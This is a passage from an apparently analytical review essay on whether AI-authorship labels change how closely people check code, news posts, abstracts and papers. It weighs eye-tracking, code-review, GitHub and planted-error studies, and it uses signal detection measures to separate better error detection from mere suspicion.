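| Machine | 21.7 seconds | 78.0% |
| Man | 21.7 seconds | 79.7% |
| Woman | 20.8 seconds | 84.4% |

The identical times for changes labelled as written by machines and by men are weak evidence against heavier scrutiny, because each change stayed on the screen for only 25 seconds. Even if every participant had used all 25 seconds on every machine-labelled change, the average would have risen by 3.3 seconds, or 15%. The study therefore could not have shown a 60% increase like the one Khojah and colleagues found for complex code.

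The time limit left more room for reviews to get shorter, and students did spend significantly less time on changes supposedly written by women. They also accepted more of these changes. Lighter checking could have raised the acceptance rate, but students might also have decided more quickly when they saw nothing to object to.

Huang and colleagues report that participants were less likely to accept machine-labelled changes, citing a test of all three acceptance rates together (p < 0.05). Such a result suggests that the three rates are not all equal, but it doesn't show which ones differ. The rate for women differs most from the other two. If the 1,722 decisions were split evenly between the three labels, a simple comparison of machines with men gives a p-value of about 0.5, so chance could easily explain the difference of less than two percentage points. The researchers also describe machine-labelled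 changes as 4% less likely to be accepted, but that figure compares machines with the average for men and women.

In a survey after the scan, Huang and colleagues counted 23 comments from students that the changes labelled machine-generated were worse and 8 that they were better, although people had written all the changes. The eye tracker recorded usable data from 24 students, and the supposed author had no significant effect on their number of fixations, fixation time or saccade length across the whole screen. The 25-second limit also affects these results.

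Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, had only ten participants, all students. Each reviewed six fixes to a Java charting program, three under the name of a repair tool and three under the name of an invented programmer, with up to ten minutes per review. The reviews took an average of 348 seconds with the machine label and 350 with the human one. Students accepted 60% of the machine-labelled fixes and 52% of the human-labelled ones. Their decisions were correct 65% of the time for machine-labelled fixes and 60% for human-labelled ones. None of these differences was significant.

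The label did seem to change where the students looked. They spent more time on the program's code when they believed a person had written the fix, and more on the tests when they believed a machine had. This would be a sensible way to check a repair tool, because such tools often produce fixes that pass the available tests without solving the underlying problem. A reviewer of an AI-labelled paper might similarly spend less time on the argument and more on the references, without changing the total review time.

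The evidence for this shift is thin. The study had only ten students, and although Bertram and colleagues report a significant overall result (p < 0.05), the statistic they give, F(1, 5) = 2.149, would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.2.

Fixation time can be much shorter than review time. In the same study, the students made about 350 fixations per review, each lasting roughly a quarter of a second, for a total of only 80 or 90 seconds in a review that lasted almost six minutes.

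Bertram and colleagues expected distrust to shorten saccades because they thought a distrustful reviewer would search less efficiently, whereas Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of a thorough review. If an AI label had shortened saccades in either experiment, the two teams would have interpreted the result in opposite ways. Long saccades don't necessarily indicate a careless review, since Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which students found defects faster when they scanned the whole program.

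### Labels on posts, news and art

Outside code review, an AI label sometimes makes people spend less time looking at the content. For *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in June 2025 with 60 students at a high school in Henan, China. The students viewed six replies by AI bots on social media and six news posts with AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, one saw short labels, and one more detailed labels. On the news posts, the detailed label included a request to judge the image carefully.

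| Label | Average fixation time on bot replies | Average fixation time on news posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 seconds | 2.52 seconds |
| Short | 1.35 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Detailed | 1.17 seconds | 2.26 seconds |

The short label reduced the time spent on bot replies by 21% but increased the time spent on news posts by 12%. The detailed label reduced the time spent on both, even though it included a request to be careful with the news images. Chen and colleagues give no statistical test for these averages, and with about 20 students in each group, some of the differences may be due to chance.

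The results for the short label fit the idea that distrust leads to checking. It made students trust the bots more and the news posts less, and they looked at the bots' replies for less time and the news posts for longer. But the results for the detailed label don't fit. It made students less willing to share the news posts, yet they looked at them for less time. Two or three seconds is also hardly enough to check anything, and only a few students described looking for sources or comparing information when they judged AI content.

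A label can also lower ratings without changing gaze. Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025), in *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, showed 92 students the same 24 religious pictures, all made by the image generator DALL-E 2. Half of the students believed that art students had made the pictures, and the other half knew that AI had. The second group rated the pictures lower, but the groups did not differ in the number or length of their fixations, the length of their saccades or any of four other eye measures. The label therefore seems to have lowered ratings directly rather than through closer scrutiny. But as with the short stories, suspicious viewers had little to check.

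### Why people might look for longer

Participants in Khojah and colleagues' experiment may have had longer fixation times because they were searching for errors. Some said they expected AI to make logical mistakes that tests would miss. One of these developers spent around two minutes on a labelled piece of code and later went back to another. Khojah and colleagues also cite a study by Tang, Chen and colleagues in which developers searched harder when they knew the code was AI-generated.

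They also cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs. Finding bugs could have caused the longer looking, rather than the other way around, because someone who has just spotted a bug will naturally stare at it while working out what is wrong.

Participants may instead have found the code harder to understand when it carried an AI label, even though the code itself was the same. A reviewer who believes a competent colleague wrote an odd line can assume it does something useful and move on. Under an AI label, the same reviewer may have to work out what the line does. This takes longer, and it could expose an error even if the reviewer only wanted to understand the code.

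Curiosity about the label could also add time. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, had people read short news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and obtained usable eye-tracking data from 30 of them. Average fixation time was 10% higher with the one-line disclosure than with none, and 7% lower with the detailed one. Across all articles, only the difference between the one-line and detailed disclosures was significant (p = 0.02). For lifestyle articles, fixation times were also significantly longer with the one-line disclosure than with none.

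Prajod and colleagues suggest that a brief label makes readers wonder what the AI did, while a detailed one explains it. Their fixation times include the disclosure itself, but this can't explain why readers spent less time overall with the detailed disclosure, which was much longer than the brief one. The comparison with unlabelled articles is less reliable, because everyone read those first and may have been more tired or more practised when they reached the labelled ones.

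The difference between the two types of AI use also fits curiosity better than a search for errors. A one-line disclosure of vague AI help with editing increased fixation time by 12%, but a disclosure that AI had largely generated the article increased it by only 8%. Readers worried about AI errors should have shown the larger increase when told that AI had generated most of the article. The gap is small, though, and Prajod and colleagues did not test whether the two increases differed. They also found almost no difference in pupil size or in how demanding participants found the reading, so there is little sign that the disclosures made the articles harder to process.

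If curiosity is the main cause, the effect should fade once a reviewer has seen many labels and shrink when authors explain exactly how they used AI. A reviewer looking for errors would have less reason to stop checking. A detailed statement might help them decide what to check, for example by revealing that an AI ran the statistical analysis.

A label could also distract reviewers. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, even participants who said they had treated all the code alike tended to glance at the prompt or the labelled sections, and the highlighting probably also drew their eyes there. A reviewer who keeps glancing at a label may lose their place and have to reread a line, which adds fixation time without making them more likely to find an error. They may also miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

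## Reference checks, test runs and other verification

A reviewer can spend a minute reading a sentence without checking it. If a paper reports that 41 of 62 patients (71%) improved, rereading the sentence won't reveal the error, but dividing 41 by 62 takes a few seconds and gives 66%. Other checks take longer and require going beyond the paper, such as opening a cited article, running the code or asking the authors for their data.

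Actions like these are better evidence of checking than reading time is. A confused or distracted reviewer may spend longer on the page, but is unlikely to run the tests for that reason. These actions also tend to reveal errors faster than rereading does, which means a higher λ in the checking-time model.

The best evidence of what reviewers checked is a log, an automatic record of what they opened, clicked or ran. If researchers ask reviewers afterwards, some will have forgotten what they checked, and others won't want to admit that they checked nothing. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on how people search for information, recorded the web pages that participants opened, partly because participants might not have reported all their sources. Logs are also imperfect, because a reviewer may open an article and never read it, or do a calculation in their head and leave no record.

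People often check little, even when they know an AI wrote the text. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants rarely followed up the references in chatbots' answers. The highest rates were for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. But the participants were looking for answers, and a reviewer has more reason to look for faults.

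### What code reviewers say they check

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that other developers review before accepting. Respondents answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. When asked directly, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change than for a human-written one, 27.6% said about the same and 11.3% said less.

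| What respondents say they do | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Run or inspect tests to verify complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Ask the author, or the person who prompted the AI, to clarify the logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Block approval if doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence if doubt remains | 44.7% | 28.7% |
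| Approve but note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Respondents described using different checks for AI-written changes, not more checks. They selected an average of 2.90 ways of verifying complicated logic in AI-written changes and 3.03 in human-written ones. When they ranked eight review activities by the time each takes, running the code ranked higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, while reading the description and writing feedback ranked lower. These rankings can't show whether the whole review takes longer.

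Reviewers also put less faith in the tests they ran on AI-written changes. For human-written changes, 41.0% said that tests of the risky behaviour usually convinced them to approve, but only 23.8% said so for AI-written changes. For AI-written changes, 55.2% wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones.

Much of the rise in blocking may belong on the direct path, even though it looks like heavier scrutiny. The survey question described a part of the change that was probably correct but that the reviewer could not verify in time. A reviewer who blocks approval at that point has only become less willing to accept the doubt and has not found an error, though the delay might lead someone to find one later. If reviewers of research papers react the same way, some will lower an AI-labelled paper's score for claims they could not verify, even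 though they found no more errors than they would have without the label.

All these figures are self-reported. The question about human-written changes always came first, with the AI version on the same page, so respondents could see what the researchers were comparing and may have exaggerated the contrast. They may also have been thinking of AI-written changes that really were worse. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which a human or AI label made no clear difference to whether 385 developers accepted a code revision. Reviewers may therefore be less strict in practice than they say.

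### Experiments that record checks

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, recorded whether participants checked the sources of 12 short news articles. After reading each article, participants could spend a token to reveal its source. The researchers told them that tokens were limited, but participants had enough to check every article. The first four articles had no AI disclosure. The other eight had a one-line disclosure for some participants and a detailed one for the rest. The results come from the 34 participants who noticed the disclosures.

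| Disclosure | All articles checked | Political articles checked | Lifestyle articles checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 37% | 25% |
| One line | 42% | 42% | 41% |
| Detailed | 46% | 54% | 38% |

In the team's eye-tracking results for the same three levels of disclosure, readers spent the least time looking at the text when the disclosure was detailed, even though they checked the most sources in that condition. An experimenter who measured only reading time could have concluded that detailed disclosure makes people less careful.

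However, the order of the articles is a serious problem. People who believe they have few tokens will probably save them at first and use them towards the end, and eight participants said they had used one because they had reached the last article. So checking could have increased even without any disclosure. Order can't explain the difference between the one-line and detailed disclosures, because both came in the later sessions, but that difference is only about a third of an article per reader.

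Distrust does not explain the pattern well either. The detailed disclosure significantly increased source checks for political articles (p = 0.046), where trust ratings had hardly changed. In interviews, 22 participants said they had checked a source because the topic interested them, 19 mentioned trust and only four mentioned the use of AI. A token also revealed only the headline of the source article and the logo of the news organisation, so nobody could use the check to verify a fact.

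In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided the order problem by randomly dividing 28 participants into two groups. Both groups received the same faulty code, written by the AI tool GitHub Copilot, but only one was told where it came from. Software recorded their eye movements and their actions in the programming tool, such as opening files and running the program. The informed group searched more, used Copilot more often and reported a higher mental workload.

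Both groups worked on the same code, so this is better evidence than the survey or the news experiment that an AI label increases effort. But participants had to repair the code as well as check it, so some of the extra Copilot use may have been for writing fixes. Reviewers of research papers don't normally have to repair them. Hearing that Copilot had written the code may also have reminded the informed group to use Copilot. With 14 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

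### Editing AI-written abstracts

An experiment with scientific text found no increase in effort. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026, *Accepted with Minor Revisions*) asked 297 people with a computer science background to edit three abstracts each for an imaginary conference, with a chance of a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their work. Some received abstracts from published papers, and others received versions GPT-4o wrote from the same papers. About half were told whether their abstracts came from a person or an AI.

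The researchers recorded every keystroke and measured how many characters differed between the version the editor received and the final one. Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published original and decided by majority vote whether to accept it. The reviewers never saw a label, so their decisions were blind.

| Original text | Editor knew the source | Average edit | Accepted |
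|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | No | 245 characters | 70.6% |
| AI-written | Yes | 210 characters | 77.3% |
| Human-written | No | 310 characters | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 characters | 73.6% |

Editors who knew that an AI had written the abstract changed slightly less of it, although the drop could easily be chance (p = 0.176). The drop was larger among editors who were willing to use AI for their own writing. Telling editors that a person had written the abstract also reduced their edits, and that result was significant (p = 0.045).

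Editors accepted more of the AI-written abstracts when they knew the source, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.081). More heavily edited abstracts were more likely to be accepted (p < 0.05), and Hazra and colleagues report a marginal indirect effect in which disclosure changed the amount of editing, which in turn changed the decision. The averages don't fit this explanation, because if more editing helps and disclosure reduced editing, acceptance should have fallen. The informed editors may have made fewer but better changes, or the rise may be due to chance.

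Editing an abstract is different from reviewing a paper. Most editors were improving style, while Tang and colleagues' participants were looking for bugs. An AI label may increase effort more when people expect to find definite errors, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

### Reviews of AI-written code on GitHub

Records from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, cover far more reviews than any experiment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 projects. Conversations started by a human reviewer had 11.8% more comments when an AI agent had written the code than when a human had. The average for human-written code was 1.76 comments, so the increase is about one extra comment in every five conversations.

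Some of the extra comments came from the AI agents, which often replied to the reviewer. In one conversation of 16 turns, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one. The reviewer had to keep writing, mostly to find out what the agent could do. Conversations about agent-written code were longer but led to changes less often. After the first round of human comments, 17.5% ended with a related change to the code, compared with 47.6% when a person had written it.

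Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that many AI-written changes seem to have gone unchecked. Of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, 61.4% had no recorded review, about 23% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

In projects that received both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing the two kinds about equally often, at 30.1% and 30.8% respectively. The content of the reviews differed more. About 26% of human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to AI tools, compared with under 2% for human-written changes. Excluding these instructions and other automated commands, people wrote about 43 review comments per 100 agent-written changes and 74 per 100 human-written ones. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks".

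The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Zhong and colleagues counted only conversations that someone had started, while Duma and colleagues also counted changes that nobody discussed. Reviewers may skip many AI-written changes and discuss others at length, much as the checking-time model predicts when a reviewer can also reject a paper unread. But the lack of a comment doesn't prove that nobody read a change, since a developer can read it carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without commenting.

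Neither study can isolate the effect of an AI label, because the AI-written code differed from the human-written code. If AI-written changes were 50% longer than human-written ones and received 12% more comments, they would receive about 25% fewer comments per line. AI-written changes may also be more complex or contain more errors. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for size or complexity, and they did not know how carefully the person using the agent had checked its work before submitting it.

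### Reference checks by reviewers of research papers

There appears to be no published log of which references reviewers open, whether or not the paper has an AI label. Journals do record other parts of the process. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) uses data from ScholarOne, a system that handles over three million manuscripts a year, and the data include when each invited reviewer replied. But reviewers probably look up references in an ordinary browser tab, outside the journal's system.

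The available evidence again comes from reviewers' own accounts. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers who had published at a leading conference on AI or human–computer interaction. Few said they check almost all citations to work they don't know. Participants said they check citations for methods more thoroughly than citations for background, and one interviewee estimated that only three to five of a paper's hundred citations might be truly important. Lack of time was an obstacle for 87.7% of survey respondents, and 63.1% had trouble finding the relevant passage in the cited source.

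Searching for a title exposes most invented references, but other errors take more work to find. Fang and colleagues give the example of a 1980 letter that reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotic drugs. Authors have often cited it as evidence that opioids are not addictive, and fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that it covered only hospital patients. A reviewer who searched for the title would find a real publication and might move on. An AI label that prompts only this check would not help the reviewer catch the misleading claim.

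Some interviewees said they had become more worried about citations as AI-generated references became common. But people also check citations for reasons other than suspicion. One reviewer opened references mainly to learn about the research, much like the newsreaders who revealed sources because the topic interested them. In the survey, respondents who considered citations more trustworthy reported checking more of them, the opposite of what one would expect from the checking-time model. This might be because conscientious reviewers check more and gain confidence when they find that most citations are sound. Fang and colleagues did not ask how an AI label on a particular paper would change what reviewers check.

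## Whether reviewers find more errors when work is labelled as AI-made

A reviewer who reads for longer or runs more tests may still find no additional errors. To measure whether the extra effort helps, researchers need to know how many errors the work contains, and for an ordinary paper nobody knows. They can instead add faults, called *planted errors*, to a text or program and count how many reviewers catch each one. If a paper has ten planted errors and a reviewer reports four, the reviewer's *hit rate* is 40%.

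To test the effect of an AI label, an experimenter can give many reviewers the same faulty paper, tell a random half of them that an AI wrote it, and compare the share of errors each group finds. The label doesn't have to be true, because people usually believe it. In *Human or machine?*, an experiment on correcting translations, 90% of participants thought a human translation was machine-made when it was labelled that way, compared with 10% when it was labelled as human.

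### How many errors reviewers normally miss

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, describe a trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. They sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper and did about as well on the other two, averaging 2.71 and 3.0.

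The average reviewer missed at least six major errors in each paper, which leaves plenty for a more suspicious reviewer to find. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a medical trial assigns patients to treatments. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will notice most major errors, particularly those about the context of a study.

The trial also tested whether short training helps reviewers find errors. Two of the three groups received it, either face to face or from a self-taught package. On the next paper, the trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. The trained reviewers did not spend longer on the paper. Six months later, their advantage was no longer apparent.

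Reviewers can find more errors in the same amount of time, probably because they know better where to look. An AI label could have the same effect if it leads reviewers to expect certain kinds of error. An experimenter who measured only reading time would then miss part of the label's effect on scrutiny.

Reviewers in the trial also differed a lot in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors, which is large compared with an average of 2.58. With this much variation, an experimenter would need about 57 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of one error, and about 227 in each group for an effect of half an error.

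Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, the seven planted errors that no system found were all places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Human reviewers may have the same difficulty, since rereading a paper doesn't show what has been left out. It is also unclear how closely Litvak's mix of errors resembles the mix in real papers.

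Reviewers may not report every error they notice. Someone who has found three fatal flaws may not bother to write down a fourth. An AI label could therefore change how many errors reviewers report without changing how many they notice. A reviewer might list more faults to justify a harsh verdict, or fewer because detailed feedback seems wasted on an AI.

Detection rates also depend on the task. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted student writing, 639 participants looked for 12 planted errors: fabricated citations, logical fallacies and conclusions that did not match the evidence. They caught 54% on average, almost twice the rate for major errors at the *BMJ*. One of the four groups caught 61%, and the other three caught 51% to 53%. The researchers accounted for false positives when comparing the groups, which matters because a group can also catch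 more errors by objecting more often.

### Better detection or more complaints

Suppose an AI label raises reviewers' hit rate, the share of real errors they report, from 40% to 60%. The reviewers may have become better at finding errors, or they may just be marking more passages as wrong. A reviewer who marked every sentence as wrong would have a hit rate of 100%. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters also need the *false alarm rate*, which is the share of sound passages that a reviewer reports as faulty.

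Psychologists combine the two rates using signal detection theory. They assume that every passage makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Faulty passages cause more suspicion on average, but a passage that is correct and clumsily written can seem worse than a well-hidden error. The reviewer reports any passage that raises suspicion above some threshold.

*Sensitivity*, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is how well a reviewer tells faulty passages from sound ones. The *criterion*, or c, is how much suspicion a reviewer needs before reporting an error, so a lower c means more reports of both kinds. This c has nothing to do with the cost of a minute in the checking-time model. The formulas are:

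d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. It is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above.

Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Since 10% of sound passages exceed the reviewer's threshold, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average sound passage. Since 40% of faulty passages exceed it, it is 0.25 standard deviations above the average faulty passage. The distance between the two averages, d′, is therefore about 1.03 standard deviations.

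The table shows two ways a label could raise this reviewer's hit rate to 60%. The last two columns are for a hypothetical paper of 100 passages, ten of which are faulty.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Real errors reported | Sound passages reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 4 | 9 |
| Label, more ready to complain | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 6 | about 20 |
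| Label, better at detecting errors | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 6 | 9 |

The reviewer who is more ready to complain finds two extra errors but also objects to about 11 more sound passages. Their d′ stays the same because they are no better at telling good passages from bad ones. Closer checking should look more like the bottom row, where the reviewer finds the same two extra errors with no more false alarms.

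The value of c also falls in the bottom row, although this reviewer is no quicker to object to sound passages. c is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the average sound passage and the average faulty one, and that midpoint moves towards the threshold when faulty passages become easier to recognise. A lower c alone therefore doesn't prove that a label made reviewers quicker to object to sound passages.

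The formulas break down when a reviewer finds every error or raises no false alarms, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors in the paper, and adjusts false alarms the same way. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it to measure how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones. With this correction, a reviewer who finds all four planted errors has a hit rate of 90%, while one who finds all 40 has a rate of almost 99%, so d′ is a rough measure when a paper contains only a few planted errors.

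False alarms are harder to count than planted errors that reviewers catch, because a passage without a planted error may still contain a real one. If a reviewer objects to such a passage, someone has to check whether the objection is correct, preferably without knowing whether the reviewer saw an AI label.

Hits and false alarms are easier to count when reviewers give one verdict on each whole item. Rejecting a faulty program is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm.

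### More repaired bugs in code from Copilot

In a 2024 study of GitHub Copilot, Tang and colleagues found that people repaired more bugs when they knew the code came from an AI. The 28 participants, mostly students, worked on three Java programs: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. The programs contained 12 bugs across nine faulty pieces of code. In the zoo program, for example, Copilot's code gave lions feathers. Participants had 20 minutes for each program and could run it but not go online.

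The 14 people who were told that Copilot had written the code repaired 57.7% of the bugs, while the 14 who were not told repaired 44.6% (p = 0.0417), a difference of about one and a half bugs per person. The informed group did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. The other group was nearly blind to the code's origin, as 11 of its 14 members said afterwards that they had not realised an AI had written it.

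The size of the effect is uncertain. If the statistical test compared the averages of 14 participants in each group, the p-value implies a 95% interval from almost zero to about 26 percentage points. Copilot was also much weaker then than today's coding tools. Participants called some of its bugs ridiculous, and a label may help reviewers less with subtle errors.

The experiment is valuable because it measured effort and results in the same people. Informed participants had 23% more fixation time per program (254 seconds compared with 207, p = 0.050) and rated their own effort higher (p = 0.042). They also seemed to use search and navigation tools more often to trace how the code worked (4.6 times per program compared with 2.8, p = 0.078). The label led to more effort, and the group that made more effort repaired more bugs, as the scrutiny path predicts.

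But more time probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In the checking-time model, someone who finds 44.6% of errors would find about 51.6% after working 23% longer. By this rough calculation, the extra time accounts for about 7 of the 13 percentage points. The rest could come from looking in better places, from Copilot's help or from chance.

The informed group had a better idea of where to look. The comments in the programs were mostly the prompts that had produced the faulty code, so participants who knew about Copilot had a reason to compare the code with the comments. They spent less time on the separate task instructions (49 seconds compared with 67, p = 0.029), and Tang and colleagues conclude that they paid more attention to the prompts instead.

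The evidence that this shift helped people repair bugs is weak. The correlation between repairs and the balance of time spent on code and comments was only 0.103 (p = 0.066), which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. The measure is also confusing, because Tang and colleagues define it as time on code divided by time on comments but interpret a higher value as more attention to the comments.

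Repairing a bug is also different from finding one. A participant could notice a bug but run out of time to fix it. Some participants deleted and rewrote whole sections, which can remove a bug that nobody has identified. Copilot could also write replacement code, so some of the improvement may reflect the informed group's apparently heavier use of Copilot (11.2 times per program compared with 6.1, p = 0.093) rather than better detection.

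The experiment can't distinguish better detection from general suspicion, because all the code that participants had to repair contained bugs. They had no sound code to reject by mistake, so neither a false alarm rate nor d′ can be calculated. If Tang and colleagues had included nine sound pieces, the informed group might have rewritten more of those as well. Participants also didn't score the code's quality, so the results don't show whether the label would have produced a score gap.

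### No clear effect on accepting code revisions

A larger experiment, reported in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), included both correct and incorrect code. While reviewing a set of changes to a program, 385 participants had to accept or reject a revision written in response to a reviewer's comment. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the revision was labelled as human-made or AI-made, and they took into account whether the revision was correct.

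Participants could err by accepting an incorrect revision, which Singh and colleagues call *over-compliance* (a miss in signal detection terms), or by rejecting a correct one, which they call *under-compliance* (a false alarm). If the AI label made people check more carefully, over-compliance should fall without a rise in under-compliance. If it only made them suspicious, over-compliance should still fall, but under-compliance should rise.

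In Singh and colleagues' study, the AI label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex (p < 0.05), but there was no statistically supported evidence that the label changed this effect. Khojah and colleagues found that an AI label increased fixation time most on complex code. If Singh and colleagues' participants also looked longer at complex AI-labelled code, the extra time did not clearly help them catch incorrect revisions.

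An effect as large as the one Tang and colleagues found could still have gone undetected. If half of the 385 participants saw an incorrect revision, and half of those saw the AI label, each group would have about 96 people. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points, but a less than 50% chance of detecting a difference of 13 points.

Participants may also overlook a label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the people whose text named an AI as its source later said the text had no source. If a similar share of code reviewers overlooked the label, a 13-point effect on those who noticed it would shrink to about 5 points on average. An average can also hide opposite reactions, as when one reviewer checks an AI's revision more carefully while another trusts the AI and accepts it.

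### Labels on headlines and science posts

Experiments on news and social media often include both true and false claims. If an AI label makes people check more carefully, they should believe false claims less but still believe true ones. If it only makes them suspicious, they should believe both less.

An experiment with a single text can't distinguish these possibilities. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers showed a text to a random sample of UK adults and told half of them that an AI had generated it. Those who saw the label considered the text less accurate. Closer checking could explain this only if the text contained errors.

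*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports an experiment with true and false headlines. Labelling human-written headlines as AI-generated reduced ratings of their accuracy and people's willingness to share them by 0.12 points (95% interval 0.04 to 0.20), compared with unlabelled headlines seen by the same group. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, and if anything larger for true ones, so the label made people more suspicious but no better at spotting false news. The researchers attribute the drop to readers assuming that a labelled headline is entirely the work of an AI.

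Labels on images can have a similar effect on how people judge the claims beside them. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) compared a group that saw correct AI labels with a group that saw some wrong or missing ones. When a claim appeared with an AI-generated image, the group with correct labels was better at recognising false claims but worse at recognising true ones (p < 0.001 for both). A reader who looked only at the false claims would wrongly conclude that the labels had made people more careful.

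A study in China found almost the opposite of what we would expect if an AI label made people check more carefully. In the study, 433 people rated the credibility of eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4 had written all the posts, four of them accurate and four based on debunked rumours. Some posts, chosen at random for each participant, carried a red warning that AI had generated the content.

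The warning lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.21 points and raised that of false ones. The coefficients of the researchers' model seem to imply that the rise was about 0.7 points. If disbelieving a false post counts as a hit and disbelieving an accurate one as a false alarm, the warning reduced hits and increased false alarms. A change in suspicion alone can't explain this result, because participants became worse at telling true posts from false ones.

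The researchers suggest that people see AI as objective, which makes false claims sound more factual, but also as cold, which makes accurate explanations less convincing. They note that attitudes to AI are relatively favourable in China. Chen and colleagues similarly found that a short AI label increased Chinese students' trust in replies by social media bots.

Another possibility is that the warning made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen accurate posts rated above 3.5 in an earlier test and false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5. If the warning led participants to give ratings closer to the middle of the scale, accurate posts would score lower and false ones higher. Uncertainty alone would not explain why the ratings of false posts seem to have moved so much further, but uncertainty combined with some trust in AI might.

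Participants with more negative attitudes to AI were mainly harsher on accurate posts, and not much better at spotting false ones. Among them, the AI label reduced the credibility of accurate posts more strongly on both topics, but it raised the credibility of false posts less on only one topic. Reviewers who dislike AI may still check AI-labelled work more carefully in other settings.

### Why the results might differ

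The three main experiments differ in how much participants could check and in what the AI label replaced.

| Task | How participants could check | Included sound items? | Comparison group saw | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair code from Copilot | Run the program and trace the code | No | No information about the source | More bugs repaired |
| Accept or reject a code revision | Examine the code | Yes | A human label | No supported effect |
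| Rate science posts | Mostly rely on what they already knew | Yes | No label | Accurate posts less credible, false ones more |

Someone who suspects a bug can run the program to check, while someone rating a health post in a survey has little to go on except prior knowledge. In the checking-time model, suppose a label makes a reviewer check for 20 minutes instead of 14. The chance of finding an existing error rises from 50% to 63% if λ = 0.05, but only from 7% to 10% if λ = 0.005.

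The absence of sound code in Tang and colleagues' experiment may also explain why they found an improvement when Singh and colleagues did not. The reviewer in the earlier example becomes more ready to complain but no better at detecting errors. If every item is faulty, their share of correct decisions rises from 40% to 60%. If half the items are sound, it rises only from 65% to 69%, because the extra false alarms cancel most of the extra hits.

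Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Tang and colleagues' study had to repair the bugs. A suspicious person may rewrite code, but they still have to know how to make it work. Singh and colleagues also distinguished wrongly rejecting a revision from wrongly accepting one, so a large rise in suspicion should have shown up as more rejections of correct revisions.

The labels also gave people different amounts of useful information. Participants who learned that Copilot had written the code also learned that the comments were prompts, and some expected an AI to make mistakes in the logic rather than in the details. A warning that AI had generated a health post didn't indicate which claim might be wrong. The training in the *BMJ* trial similarly improved detection without increasing the time reviewers spent, so knowing what to look for may matter as much as looking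 harder.

These differences could reconcile the two code experiments. The label may improve detection modestly, enough to show when people can run the code and know where to look, but too little for Singh and colleagues to detect. The science posts are harder to explain this way. Participants' inability to check the posts explains why a label might not help, but not why it would make false posts more believable. For that to happen, participants must have trusted the AI or become less confident in their own judgement.

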